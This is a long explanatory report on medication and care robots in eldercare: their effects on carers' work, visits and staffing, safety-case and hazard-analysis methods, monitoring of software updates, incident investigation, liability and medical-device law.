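Before a robot arrives, someone has to decide whether the client can use it and, in some places, get the client's consent. Residents of Finnish assisted living rent their homes from the care provider. They often have to consent in writing to new technology there, according to Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026), in *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* Written consent is hard to arrange with someone who has dementia.

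Keeping the doses in a robot up to date is less predictable work than loading it. *Health professionals’ experiences with the implementation of a digital medication dispenser* reports that altering pre-packed bags by hand after a prescription change had led to mistakes in Norwegian home care before the dispensers arrived. With a robot, a carer also has to open the machine to reach the bags.

Alerts can lead to unplanned visits, since only home care staff can unlock a missed dose. Before overriding the lock, a carer needs to find out why the client missed the dose and whether it is too late to take it. In the Finnish trial, 91% of the carers were practical nurses, who have vocational training rather than a degree. For some medicines they would probably have to ask a registered nurse or a pharmacist, which would take up a second person's time.

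Carers must also explain the robot to the people who use it. One month into the trial, the time recorded as medication education had risen from 0.8 to 7.9 minutes per visit. Because clients had far fewer visits, the total was still about 11 minutes per client over five days, and it fell to about six by the second month. The form didn't separate teaching about medicines from teaching about the robot, so clients may have heard much less about their medicines than before.

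Some robots need more preparation from carers. The Dutch Robot Maatje reminds adults with autism about tasks like brushing their teeth and taking their medicines. According to IO+'s *Deploying a care robot gives staff more room for guidance* (2026), carers have to program it with tasks and wording that suit each client. Some clients found the robot childish or disliked its camera, so how carers introduced it mattered a great deal.

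Carers also have technical chores. In *It is a matter of convenience* (Frennert, Skagert and Williamsson, 2024), about 60 Swedish eldercare workers photographed the technology they used and described working with it. Some had to enter the same information on a phone and then again on an office computer. Others sometimes visited a client just to charge her GPS watch. In one home, a robotic doll broke down, and the resident who carried it everywhere believed it had died. Her distress spread to other residents, and staff had to calm them as well as deal with the doll.

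Carers may get little practice with a new device. *Care relationships at stake?* covered five Norwegian municipalities, where each pilot gave dispensers to only 3 to 20 people. A carer who sees a jammed dispenser twice a year will probably have forgotten how to clear it.

### Losing touch with the medicines

Some skills may fade when carers stop sorting tablets. Väisänen and colleagues asked staff in Finnish assisted living how medicine-dispensing technology had affected their work. All 89 who answered described handing out dose bags that a pharmacy had packed by machine. Some said they were getting worse at identifying medicines and knew less about what each resident needed.

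Nobody tested these carers' knowledge, so it is unclear how much they had forgotten, but the concern is reasonable. A carer who no longer recognises a resident's tablets is less likely to notice a wrong one in the bag, and will struggle to give doses by hand if the machine breaks down. Väisänen and colleagues recommend that homes keep up these skills. A home with a robot might, for example, have carers regularly check a few residents' doses against their prescriptions, although this would use up some of the time saved.

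Health workers elsewhere have similar worries. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), one participant said schools might stop teaching nurses to take vital signs if robots took them instead. Another thought that staff who relied on a monitoring robot would miss signs that need human judgement.

### What is lost when a visit disappears

Before the Finnish robots arrived, carers saw the average client about her medicines nearly three times each weekday. Two months later, they saw her about once in five days. If she develops a chest infection, she may keep taking bags of medicine from the robot for several days, and the log will show no missed doses. Nobody will notice her cough unless she has other visits or somebody phones her.

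The time records give some support to this worry. Before the robots were introduced, carers spent about five minutes per client over five days monitoring the effects of medicines, which can include measuring blood pressure. Afterwards, they spent almost no time on it. The evidence is weak, though, because carers in the comparison group recorded almost no monitoring at any stage. They may not have done any, or they may not have counted a quick look at a client as a task to record.

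The time carers spent on medicines other than tablets, such as eye drops or injections, fell from about six minutes per client to zero, although the robot handles only tablets. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues don't explain who gave the other medicines afterwards, or whether anyone did.

Visits also give people a chance to mention things that don't seem worth a phone call. For *Designing for Caregiving*, researchers observed and interviewed seven carers in an American senior living community. Residents there mostly used their call buttons for urgent problems and saved small requests until a carer came for another reason. A resident who feels a little dizzy might tell the carer who brings her tablets but not press her call button. The carers also knew things that nobody had written down, such as which blankets a resident liked and in what order.

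Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues acknowledge that fewer visits could make clients lonelier, but they didn't measure loneliness. They also didn't measure adherence, medication errors or costs. They reported no harm from the robots, which is somewhat reassuring, but a study of 64 people over two months is too small to reveal uncommon harms.

Video calls can replace part of what a visit provides. A Homecare Association (2025) case study describes a British home care company that uses a medication robot with a built-in video link. One client, an 85-year-old woman with dementia, had been missing doses. Staff called her every day through the robot, noticed that she was having trouble with personal care, and helped her family arrange two visits a week. Another client had refused daily visits but accepted the robot.

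The case study carries the name of someone at Evondos, the robot's maker, and includes no failures, so it can't show how often this works. It does illustrate that a robot's effect on contact with carers depends on what it replaces, since these women gained contact while the Finnish clients lost it. Daily calls also take time. Five ten-minute calls a week would take 50 of the 72 minutes the Finnish robots seem to have saved, though carers would still avoid the travel.

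A robot can detect some problems itself, as the Japanese dispenser did when its user was in hospital. But it detected the problem only because she had stopped taking her medicine, and many people who fall ill keep taking theirs.

### What carers think of robots

Carers who have used or seen these technologies mostly like them. In the Swedish study, Frennert and colleagues analysed 151 photographs, of which 138 were about something convenient and 13 were about an inconvenience. Carers valued medicine cabinets that they could open with a phone, partly because the app recorded who had opened them.

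None of the Swedish carers raised concerns about losing human contact. This worried Frennert and colleagues, who suspect that staff had absorbed the optimistic language of official policy or were too short of time to object to anything that helped. The method may also have contributed, because carers were asked to photograph the technology they used, and photographs cannot easily show that visits have stopped.

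Londoño and colleagues showed videos of four robots to 298 health workers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped people walk. The workers gave the robots average overall ratings of 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. But when asked whether they intended to use such a robot within two years, they gave average answers of only 3.5 to 4.9. Participants in Mexico and Chile had a better opinion of the robots than the Americans did but were less likely to expect to use one. Cost may be part of the reason, since they also raised more concerns about which hospitals could afford robots.

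The participants' comments were less enthusiastic than their ratings. Some feared for their jobs, and many wanted a person to stay in charge. One pointed out that a carer would have to watch a robot lift a patient, so the robot wouldn't free her for other work. The same could be true of a medication robot if a resident needs someone beside her to make sure she swallows the tablet.

Carers seem most comfortable with robots that fetch and carry. In *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert (2026) had 30 nurses try a robot that delivered drinks and other items and answered requests for information. The nurses found it easy to use and were keen to have one. But they tried it in a Berlin laboratory, in sessions of about 90 minutes, and took turns playing the patient.

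A three-year project at a Catholic care home in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Bavaria, reached a similar conclusion. Carers helped choose the tasks for EDAN, a mobile robot. According to the Sonntagsblatt, robots proved most useful for fetching supplies, food and drinks, laying out equipment, and helping with paperwork and reordering. The Catholic charity Caritas, which announced the results, says this could give carers more time for residents. However, the researchers tested these tasks in a simulation-based environment inside the home, and the newspaper gives no figures for time saved on an ordinary shift.

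### More time for residents, or fewer staff?

Supporters of care robots often say that the robots free carers to spend more time with residents. A manager could also use the time saved to employ fewer carers, or to take on more clients with the same staff.

Most of the evidence that carers gain time comes from their own impressions. Carers who used Robot Maatje said they had more time for guidance and emotional support because the robot handled routine reminders. In Finnish assisted living, 48 of the 89 staff who commented on dose bags said the bags left more time for residents or other work, while 18 said the bags had made medication work heavier.

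Väisänen and colleagues also measured working time in 55 Finnish units during one week in 2024. On shifts that included medication work, staff in units with dispensing technology, mostly dose bags, spent about ten minutes less on that work, or roughly 2% of an eight-hour shift. Their direct care time was about five minutes higher, but the plausible range ran from 16 minutes less to 26 minutes more. The study therefore neither shows nor rules out that the saved time went to residents. A study of this size could easily have missed the increase even if carers had spent all ten minutes with residents.

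Sensors that monitor residents at night had a clearer effect. Units that used them had about 0.5 fewer carers on duty at night per 24 residents, and each night worker gave about 45 minutes more direct care. Both predictions may therefore be right.

Whether residents got more care in total depends on how much each carer gave without the sensors. Suppose a home with 24 residents averages 1.5 carers at night without sensors and one with them. If each carer gives *x* minutes of direct care without sensors, residents get 1.5*x* minutes without sensors and *x* + 45 with them, so they gain only if *x* is below 90. Across all shifts, carers spent about half their working time on direct care, so residents may well have received less in total, although nights are probably quieter. However, staff said that residents slept better because carers made fewer unnecessary checks. The units chose whether to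 install sensors, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

The Finnish government has introduced legislation that lets a care unit reduce its staffing by up to 0.04 carers per resident, to a minimum of 0.60, if it has technology that could replace care work. In a home with 24 residents, the full reduction is almost one full-time carer, or about 38 hours a week. If 15 carers each worked five shifts a week and dose bags saved them ten minutes per shift, the bags would save about 13 hours a week. A home that used the full reduction because of dose bags alone would then lose about three times as much working time as the bags saved.

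#### Staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has the best data on robots and staffing, mainly for robots that monitor residents or help to lift them. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2017 data on 857 nursing homes, of which 26% had at least one robot. The official list of care robots includes medication robots, but the study has no separate results for them.

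Homes that buy robots may also be better managed, and good management could itself affect staffing. To separate the two effects, Eggleston and colleagues used differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. If the subsidies affected staffing only by encouraging homes to get robots, these differences can be used to estimate the robots' effect on staffing.

By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by about 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. All of the growth was in workers on non-regular contracts, who are often part-time or temporary and get fewer benefits. The survey didn't record hours, so some homes may have replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers.

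These estimates seem too large. A more direct comparison, which adjusted for many other differences between homes, gave increases of only about 4% for care workers and 7% for nurses. The subsidy method also implies that robots at least doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12 per home. The subsidies were usually worth no more than 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot, and a few inexpensive devices seem unlikely to lead a home to hire a dozen more people.

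*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a later study by an overlapping team, found a more believable effect in surveys from 2020 and 2022. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Homes with more robots also kept staff longer, used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores, but robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. These are only correlations, and homes that were already improving may have bought more robots.

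Stanford University (2026) presented the study by Eggleston and colleagues as evidence that care robots can ease labour shortages without necessarily displacing workers. This is fair as far as staff numbers go, since neither Japanese study found that robots reduced them. But Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and homes that can't fill their vacancies have little reason to dismiss staff. In a country with less of a shortage or tighter care budgets, managers might use the same robots to cut jobs.

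There is little sign that carers earn more for working with robots. In an earlier version of the 2017 analysis, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka reported that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages, which they linked to a lighter workload. The 2026 version doesn't repeat this finding, and average pay was about the same in homes with and without robots. The shift towards non-regular contracts may matter more to carers than small changes in wages. Part-time work suits some carers, but it usually comes with fewer benefits. It could also mean that each resident sees more carers, who would each have less time to learn the resident's preferences.

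## How can it be shown that a robot's care decisions are safe enough?

When a robot replaces carers' medication visits, no carer is there to notice an untaken tablet. Before a care home ends those visits, it needs good reason to believe that a carer will still find out about a missed dose. Test results alone aren't enough, because the tests may have involved healthier residents, easier medicines or an older version of the software.

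Engineers in other industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the idea grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and the rail, car, nuclear and medical industries now use it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which is about automated vehicles, requires the argument to prove safety in a specific context. By that standard, a good safety case for a robot in one home may be a poor one for the same robot in another home.

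### One claim about one function

Suppose a group of care homes wants its robots to detect missed doses and alert a carer. As in the earlier hypothetical example, the robots give 160 doses a day and residents miss 16. The manager might claim that when a resident misses a dose, a carer visits within an hour at least 95% of the time. That figure is illustrative. Residents and clinicians would have to agree on the real one, and they would probably want it to be higher for Parkinson's tablets than for vitamins.

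The claim applies only when the robots handle just regular tablets, the bags match the current prescriptions, the network works, and at least one carer on every shift is free to answer alerts. If a home starts leaving one busy carer alone at night, the claim no longer applies, even though the robot is unchanged.

For nuclear robots, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system and specifying how it handles failures without human help. In the care homes, the autonomous part runs from the sensor reading to the message. The robot's maker could reasonably limit its safety claims to that part, but the home's claims must also cover the carer's response, because the resident is no safer until a carer arrives.

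| Step | Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the missed dose | The resident takes the tablet out and hides it | A carer checks some doses in person | Robot records compared with direct observation | Residents may behave differently when someone is watching |
| The robot sends an alert | The Wi-Fi or power fails | A separate device calls staff if the robot goes silent | Tests that cut the power and network without warning | Faults that nobody thought to test |
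| A carer reads the alert | It gets lost among minor ones | After ten minutes, the system calls a second carer | Response times on ordinary shifts, including nights | Staff may respond more slowly after months of false alerts |
| The carer does the right thing | She gives a dose too late, or twice | Written instructions for each medicine and a nurse on call | A review of what carers did after real alerts | New staff and rarely used medicines |

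Safety engineers often draw an argument like this as a diagram that links each claim to its evidence. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) explains that this makes a safety case easier to understand and review critically. The case needs critical review because the people who write it usually want to use the machine. Someone with no stake in the purchase should look for hazards that the table leaves out.

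### Searching for hazards

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. One common technique uses a fixed list of guidewords to prompt questions about how each thing the system does could go wrong. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to ethical hazards. Its seven guidewords are "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never", and each describes a difference between what the robot does and what the user expects. For a medication reminder, someone might ask what would happen if it came later than the resident expected, or never came.

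Menon and colleagues tried the method on ARI, a humanoid robot, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. They gave it three functions: reminding the user to take medication, offering a video call when the user seemed lonely, and coaching the user through stretching exercises. The five researchers were themselves the participants, and their expertise included architecture, ethics and assistive robotics. They identified 21 hazards, two of which were missing from the British guidance on robot ethics that they used for comparison. One of those two was that a robot might wrongly classify a user as lonely, which might make the user start to doubt their own feelings.

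None of the 21 hazards concerns the medication reminder, because the group ran short of time and covered only the video call, the exercises and the robot's body. The results also come only from the words "more", "less" and "opposite", although "late" and "never" are probably the most important ones for medicines. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that using themselves as participants may have biased the results. The trial shows that the method can prompt useful questions, but it does not provide evidence that a medication reminder is safe.

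The hazard of self-doubt does apply to medicines. If a robot keeps telling a resident that she has missed a tablet she remembers taking, she may stop trusting her memory and take another.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, involved clinicians and patient representatives in mapping out how people would use their robot. It has two arms and supports patients who can't hold the position that a breast X-ray requires. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions or someone misreading what the system was doing, rather than from broken parts. Applying their five guidewords to the missed-dose alert gives a similar picture:

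| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot sends no alert because the compartment is empty | Nobody knows that the tablet is in the resident's pocket |
| Commission | The robot sends an alert although the resident took the tablet | A carer gives her a second one |
| Early | The alert comes before breakfast, when she usually takes it | Staff make a wasted visit and begin to distrust alerts |
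| Late | The alert comes just before the next dose | She gets two doses too close together |
| Value | The alert names the wrong resident | Someone gets another person's medicine |

The second row makes false alerts look more dangerous. The hypothetical detector sends about 2.9 a day, and if the message reads "dose missed", each one could lead a hurried carer to give a double dose, as well as wasting time. "Dose not confirmed" would be more accurate, and the robot could withhold a replacement until the carer had looked for the first tablet. Stefanakos and colleagues made similar changes to their own design, adding requirements so that safety relies less on people getting the timing or interpretation right.

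An analysis like this applies to the design, so it loses much of its value if the finished robot works differently. Its value also depends on who takes part. The CHIRON project, which built a ceiling-mounted robot to help frail older people, held workshops with care providers from hospitals and residential homes before setting its safety requirements, according to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*. A night carer might point out that agency staff have no login for the alert app, a problem academics could easily miss.

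### A robot that people ignore

Many assistive robots leave the final step to the person. For example, a robot may warn that the oven is on, but the user has to switch it off, so even an accurate warning only helps if the user acts on it. Catherine Menon, the lead author of *EHAZOP*, argues in guidance for social care that this makes social acceptability a safety matter. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon writes that a user who finds the robot rude or irritating may ignore its prompts or switch the robot off, which prevents it from performing its safety functions.

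In the experiment behind this guidance, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian (*How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance*) asked 30 participants to solve Sudoku puzzles while a mobile robot patrolled the house. The robot interrupted them four times, once about an oven, twice about power plugs and once about another robot that was overheating. It was polite to half of the participants, but with the others it passed too close, spoke from behind them and opened with "Hey!" instead of "Excuse me?" The warnings themselves were worded the same for both groups.

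People tended to respond more often to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about the plugs, when fewer people responded overall. Nearly everyone who got up for the polite robot dealt with the hazard, while some who got up for the rude one decided not to. Holthaus and colleagues call this a trend because the groups were too small to make a statistically significant result likely. They also changed several aspects of the robot's behaviour at once, so it is unclear which mattered. Still, politeness probably affects how people respond to a robot that interrupts them several times a day for years.

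Menon's remedy is a "disengagement threshold". When the user's regard for the robot falls below this threshold, the robot drops, delays or quietens its less important prompts, such as offers of food and drink, so that the user will still listen when it warns that the oven is on. This is sensible for most people, but for a resident who forgets to drink, offers of water may be among the robot's most important prompts. Staff would therefore have to decide which prompts are minor for each resident.

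The robot would also need a way to estimate its standing with a resident. It could count unanswered prompts, but she may not answer a prompt because she is asleep, can't hear it or has already taken her tablet. The safety case should therefore require that when she answers fewer prompts, a carer checks on her in her room and the robot prompts her less often.

### Checking plans by probability

A mobile robot that asks a resident about her tablets first has to reach her without knocking her over. Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to check this part of the job by calculation. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes the route planner they developed in the ALMI project, whose cooking and emergency rules appeared earlier. It works roughly as follows:

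1. The software represents the home as a network of places joined by paths. Each path has a length and a probability that the robot will get through.
2. One search finds the shortest route, and another finds the route with the highest probability of success.
3. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of success for the candidate routes before the robot sets off.
4. If a person is likely to cross a route, the software raises the risk of the nearby paths and plans again.
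5. If no route is safe enough, the robot asks the person to move, or waits.

Suppose the short route through the kitchen consists of two paths with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80. Multiplying them gives a success probability of 0.76 for the whole route. A longer route consisting of three paths at 0.99 each gives 0.97, so the robot should take the longer one.

*Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early version of the planning software gave the robot's best route a 97% chance of success in an empty home. This fell to 40% when the software expected a person to walk through a spot on the route, but a detour had about a 96% chance. The researchers also ran 25,000 simulated missions at each of 11 levels of human unpredictability. The robot completed 99.8% of missions when the person was fully predictable and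 about 88.5% when the person was fully unpredictable.

The remaining 11.5% isn't a collision rate, because a mission also failed if the robot stood still for ten steps in a row, which may be annoying but is often the safest thing to do. The 40% was calculated from risk levels that the researchers assigned and a factor that raises them near a person, not measured from how often robots bump into people. The model checker calculates correctly, but its answer will be wrong if those numbers are wrong for a particular home. Stefanakos reports that a real robot also completed missions in a home-like setting, where its own sensors prevented collisions when the person didn't move as predicted.

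All of this concerns the robot's movement, and Hamilton and colleagues explicitly exclude what the robot does when it arrives. Their method could support a claim that the robot will reach the resident's chair, but not that it is right to call her daughter about a missed tablet, let alone that she should be taking that tablet at all.

The same multiplication does work for the steps of an alert. Suppose the robot detects 80% of missed doses, 98% of its messages get through, and carers respond to 95% of those with a visit within an hour. The chance that a missed dose leads to a timely visit is then 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 74%. This is below the 95% the manager claimed, mostly because the robot fails to detect 20% of missed doses. But such a calculation cannot determine whether a resident who feels sick should skip the dose, because that depends on clinical judgement and on what she wants.

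### Safeguards that share a weakness

A second check can catch some of a weak detector's errors. With a 20% error rate, the detector wrongly records 3.2 of the 16 missed doses each day as taken. These figures are again illustrative and leave out lost messages and slow responses. If a carer checks in person and catches half of the errors, 1.6 a day remain, or about 11 a week instead of 22. The robot and the carer together then find 14.4 of the 16 missed doses, or 90%, which is much better than the robot alone but still short of the claim.

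This result depends on the carer checking independently of the robot's log. The log shows all 3.2 doses as taken, so a carer who only read it would not find that any had been missed.

| How the carer checks | Extra missed doses found per day | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| In person, catching half | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| In person for a quarter of doses, from the robot's log for the rest | 0.4 | 2.8 |
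| From the robot's log only | 0 | 3.2 |

Even the first row may be too optimistic. The chance that both checks fail is the chance that the robot overlooks a missed dose multiplied by the chance that the carer overlooks it too, given that the robot has. The carer's overall error rate may be too low an estimate of the second number, because a tablet up a resident's sleeve could fool both of them. A carer who catches half of all missed doses may catch far fewer of those the robot overlooked.

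Checking in person also takes a lot of time. Since nobody knows which records are wrong, the carer would have to check all 144 or so doses recorded as taken to find 1.6 missed ones. At a minute each, that is nearly two and a half hours a day, and about 89 of every 90 checks would find no missed dose. Few people stay alert under those conditions. A home would probably do better to check every dose of a few time-critical medicines and a random sample of the rest, and to make weaker safety claims about the rest.

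### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the homes replace the detector and then observe 750 missed doses, and a carer arrives in time after every one. The failure rate could still be above zero, because an imperfect system can have a lucky run. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.4% and 750 trials, that chance is

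0.996^750 ≈ 0.05.

A higher failure rate would make a run with no failures even less likely. So 750 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%. The limit of about 3/*n*, used earlier for the Basel dispensers, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Statisticians call this limit the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time needed at 16 missed doses a day |
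|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 | 4 days |
| 1% | 300 | 19 days |
| 0.4% | 750 | 47 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 6 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | About 5 years |

A modest claim can be tested quickly. Testing the manager's original figure of 95% takes only about 60 missed doses without a detection failure, and the old detector, which overlooked one in five missed doses, would almost certainly have failed within days. A single group of homes cannot collect enough data to support very strong claims, particularly for a medicine that residents rarely miss. If they miss two Parkinson's tablets a week, collecting 750 trials would take more than seven years.

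One failure in 750 raises the limit from 0.4% to about 0.6%. If the engineers then fix the fault, they can start counting again, but they can't keep the 749 successes and delete the failure.

The rule also holds only if the trials represent the robot's real work. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcement software chose correctly in 750 random tests. By this rule, that supports an error rate below 0.4% for random combinations of simulated conditions, but not for patients' actual days. Ramanayake and Nallur assumed accurate detection in their simulation, so no number of runs could test the first step of the manager's claim.

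Trials with real residents can be unrepresentative as well. In *The use of a humanoid robot for older people with dementia* (2024), crashes, screen failures and wrong detections confused participants during activities in aged care, and researchers stepped in to fix them. The researchers acknowledge that their help may have influenced the results, and staff on a night shift would not have a researcher there to restart the program. The number of residents also matters, because 750 missed doses from ten forgetful people provide little evidence of how the robot would respond to an eleventh who hides her tablets.

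### Monitoring and software updates

A safety case can become outdated after the robot goes into service, for example when a resident's memory gets worse, the home changes its Wi-Fi or the maker updates the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a general shift from systems that developers deliver once to software they keep changing in short cycles. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists, who wanted systems to be monitored more closely after they are introduced and identified AI governance as a gap in the standards.

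The most convenient figures to monitor can be misleading. Suppose an update makes the hypothetical detector worse, so that it wrongly confirms 40% of missed doses instead of 20%:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Adherence according to the log | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| Missed doses recorded as taken, per day | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The manager sees fewer alerts and better adherence, and might well thank the supplier. Meanwhile the number of undetected missed doses has doubled.

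Only independent checks would reveal this. If each day a carer watched 20 randomly chosen doses that the robot recorded as taken, she would find about 13 wrong records in a month before the update and about 26 in a month after it. That difference is large enough to notice. But some residents who usually hide their tablets would swallow them while a carer watched, so her count would probably be too low in both months.

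Before an update reaches every home, the maker can run it on stored recordings of difficult cases and then try it in one home. The maker should also list which evidence still applies. Tests of the tablet sensor remain valid after a change to the reminder voice, but a new detection program needs new trials, and the count of failure-free trials used in the rule of three restarts at zero. If the robot relies on a language model run by another company, the home needs to know when that model changes.

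Makers can't do all of this themselves. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a manufacturer's safety report should list the risk controls it passes on to the organisation using the system. For a medication robot, one such control might be that staff replace the bags on the day a prescription changes. A home that can't do this reliably has a gap in its safety case, even if the maker's report is flawless. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks for a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring, with timestamps or version control. This helps staff see whether a problem began with a software update or existed before it.

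### Investigating incidents

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the robot detected and why it acted as it did. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a recorder like those in aircraft. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, commands to the motors and the robot's decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

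Two features of the draft standard would need to change for medicines. The field for a decision and its reason is optional, so a robot could meet the standard without recording why it didn't call a carer. Overwriting old records is also a problem, because medication errors can stay hidden for a long time: a tablet missing from a Norwegian patient's packs went unnoticed for two months. Keeping months of video from someone's bedroom would be a serious intrusion, but a home could keep a short text record of each dose, alert and software version for a year and delete the video much sooner.

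A fictional case shows how investigators might use such a recorder. In Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, an elderly woman called Rose climbs on a chair, falls, and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. Her robot should have called for help but was wandering around the flat. The investigators work backwards from the accident, asking of each event whether the outcome would have been different without it. They find four ways in which the robot could have learned of the fall:

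- It could have heard Rose calling, but it was too far away.
- Its own sensors could have detected the fall, but a cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them.
- Sensors around the flat could have told it, but its connection to the home's central hub kept failing.
- Her alarm bracelet could have told it, but she wasn't wearing it, and its signal went through the same hub.

Even if the robot had detected the fall, it couldn't have raised the alarm without the hub. One faulty connection defeated all four of the safeguards Rose's family might have counted. The recorder also showed that the robot had detected the problem and asked Rose for help aloud several times, but she probably didn't understand the request. The investigators recommend adding a backup mobile connection and reporting faults to a maintenance engineer instead of the resident. A medication robot that sends both its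 alerts and its fault messages over one Wi-Fi network has the same weakness.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) have also tested this kind of investigation with real people. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, volunteers acted out two accidents involving a powered suit that helps the wearer lift things. The investigators, who were also volunteers, didn't know the script. They concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power before a box fell on the wearer, because every reading in the recorder had dropped to zero. They couldn't establish whether he had pushed a colleague earlier that day. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, but an unplanned fault had stopped it from recording muscle sensor data.

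If the log has no record of a tablet being removed at eight o'clock, either the resident missed the dose or the sensor wasn't working. Investigators can tell which only if the robot also records whether its sensors were working.

Investigators will also need the carer's account. The robot can record that it sent a false alert at nine, but perhaps only the carer knows that she gave a second tablet because of it. In aviation, safety investigators work separately from anyone deciding on blame or liability, so that people can speak openly. Without similar protection, a carer who fears for her job may say nothing, and the home will keep treating false alerts as harmless.

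## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

In a hypothetical case, a care home resident with diabetes injects her own insulin. Each morning a robot unlocks the compartment that holds her insulin pen, and when she takes the pen out, the software logs the dose as taken. Some mornings she picks up the pen, gets distracted and puts it back unused. The carers stopped watching her inject when the robot arrived, so they see only a record with no missed doses. Her GP sees the same record alongside high blood sugar readings, concludes that the dose is too low and raises it. The next morning she injects the full new dose, and a carer finds her barely conscious from low blood sugar.

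| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | What the sensor detects and which word goes in the log | That picking up a pen isn't the same as injecting |
| Software supplier | The program that turns a sensor reading into "taken" | How often the program was wrong in tests |
| Pharmacy | The pens and their labels | That she was reordering pens too rarely for her dose |
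| Care provider | Who gets a robot, and whether staff still watch injections | That she was becoming forgetful |
| Carer on duty | Whether to look in that morning, if she had time | That the pen was still nearly full |
| GP | The dose | That missed injections could also explain the high readings |

The pharmacy could have noticed the missed injections by comparing her orders with her prescription, although pharmacies don't necessarily make that comparison. A standard insulin pen holds 300 units, which lasts someone on 20 units a day about two weeks. If she skips a third of her injections, it lasts about three.

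The manufacturer could have prevented the harm most easily, by having the system log "pen removed" instead of "taken". The care provider had the next best chance, because it decided to stop watching the resident inject. Both made their choices in advance and had time to think, while the carer had a few minutes on a busy morning.

More than one party can be legally liable. In England, the resident would probably sue the care provider, which owes her its own duty of care and is also liable for its employees' negligence at work. A claim against the GP would depend on whether a competent doctor would have asked about missed injections before raising the dose.

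### Blaming the nearest carer

An employer's liability helps protect the carer from having to pay damages herself, but she could still lose her job. She was on duty, her login is next to the entry in the record, and she is easier to discipline than a software company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

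Many of the health workers surveyed by Londoño and colleagues wanted human oversight, but it can make this worse. If a manager has the carer tap "reviewed" on 40 log entries at the end of each shift, the home gains somebody to blame without making the resident any safer.

The usual reply is that clear duties and good records protect carers. If a written agreement names the person who decides which residents may use the robot, and the log keeps the original sensor reading, an investigator can see that the carer received a false record.

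This is right but incomplete, because whoever writes the duties can also use them to shift blame. A manual might require staff to confirm every dose in person. In the earlier example of a group of care homes, that would take nearly two and a half hours a day, so staff would skip it and then be blamed for not following the manual. A duty is fair to the carer only if she has the time, information and authority to carry it out.

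The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The EU has just weakened a broader duty to train staff. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

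### When is a care robot a medical device?

Many of the strictest rules apply only to medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a product or piece of software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Labels, instructions and advertising count as evidence of that intention. The definition excludes general wellbeing software, and EU guidance also excludes software that only stores or transmits information.

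| What the maker sells it for | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Company and everyday reminders | Usually not a medical device | Usually not regulated as one |
| Releasing and logging prescribed doses | Borderline, depending on the maker's claims | A recognised type of medical device |
| Advising on treatment | A medical device | A medical device, unless a clinician can check the reasoning |

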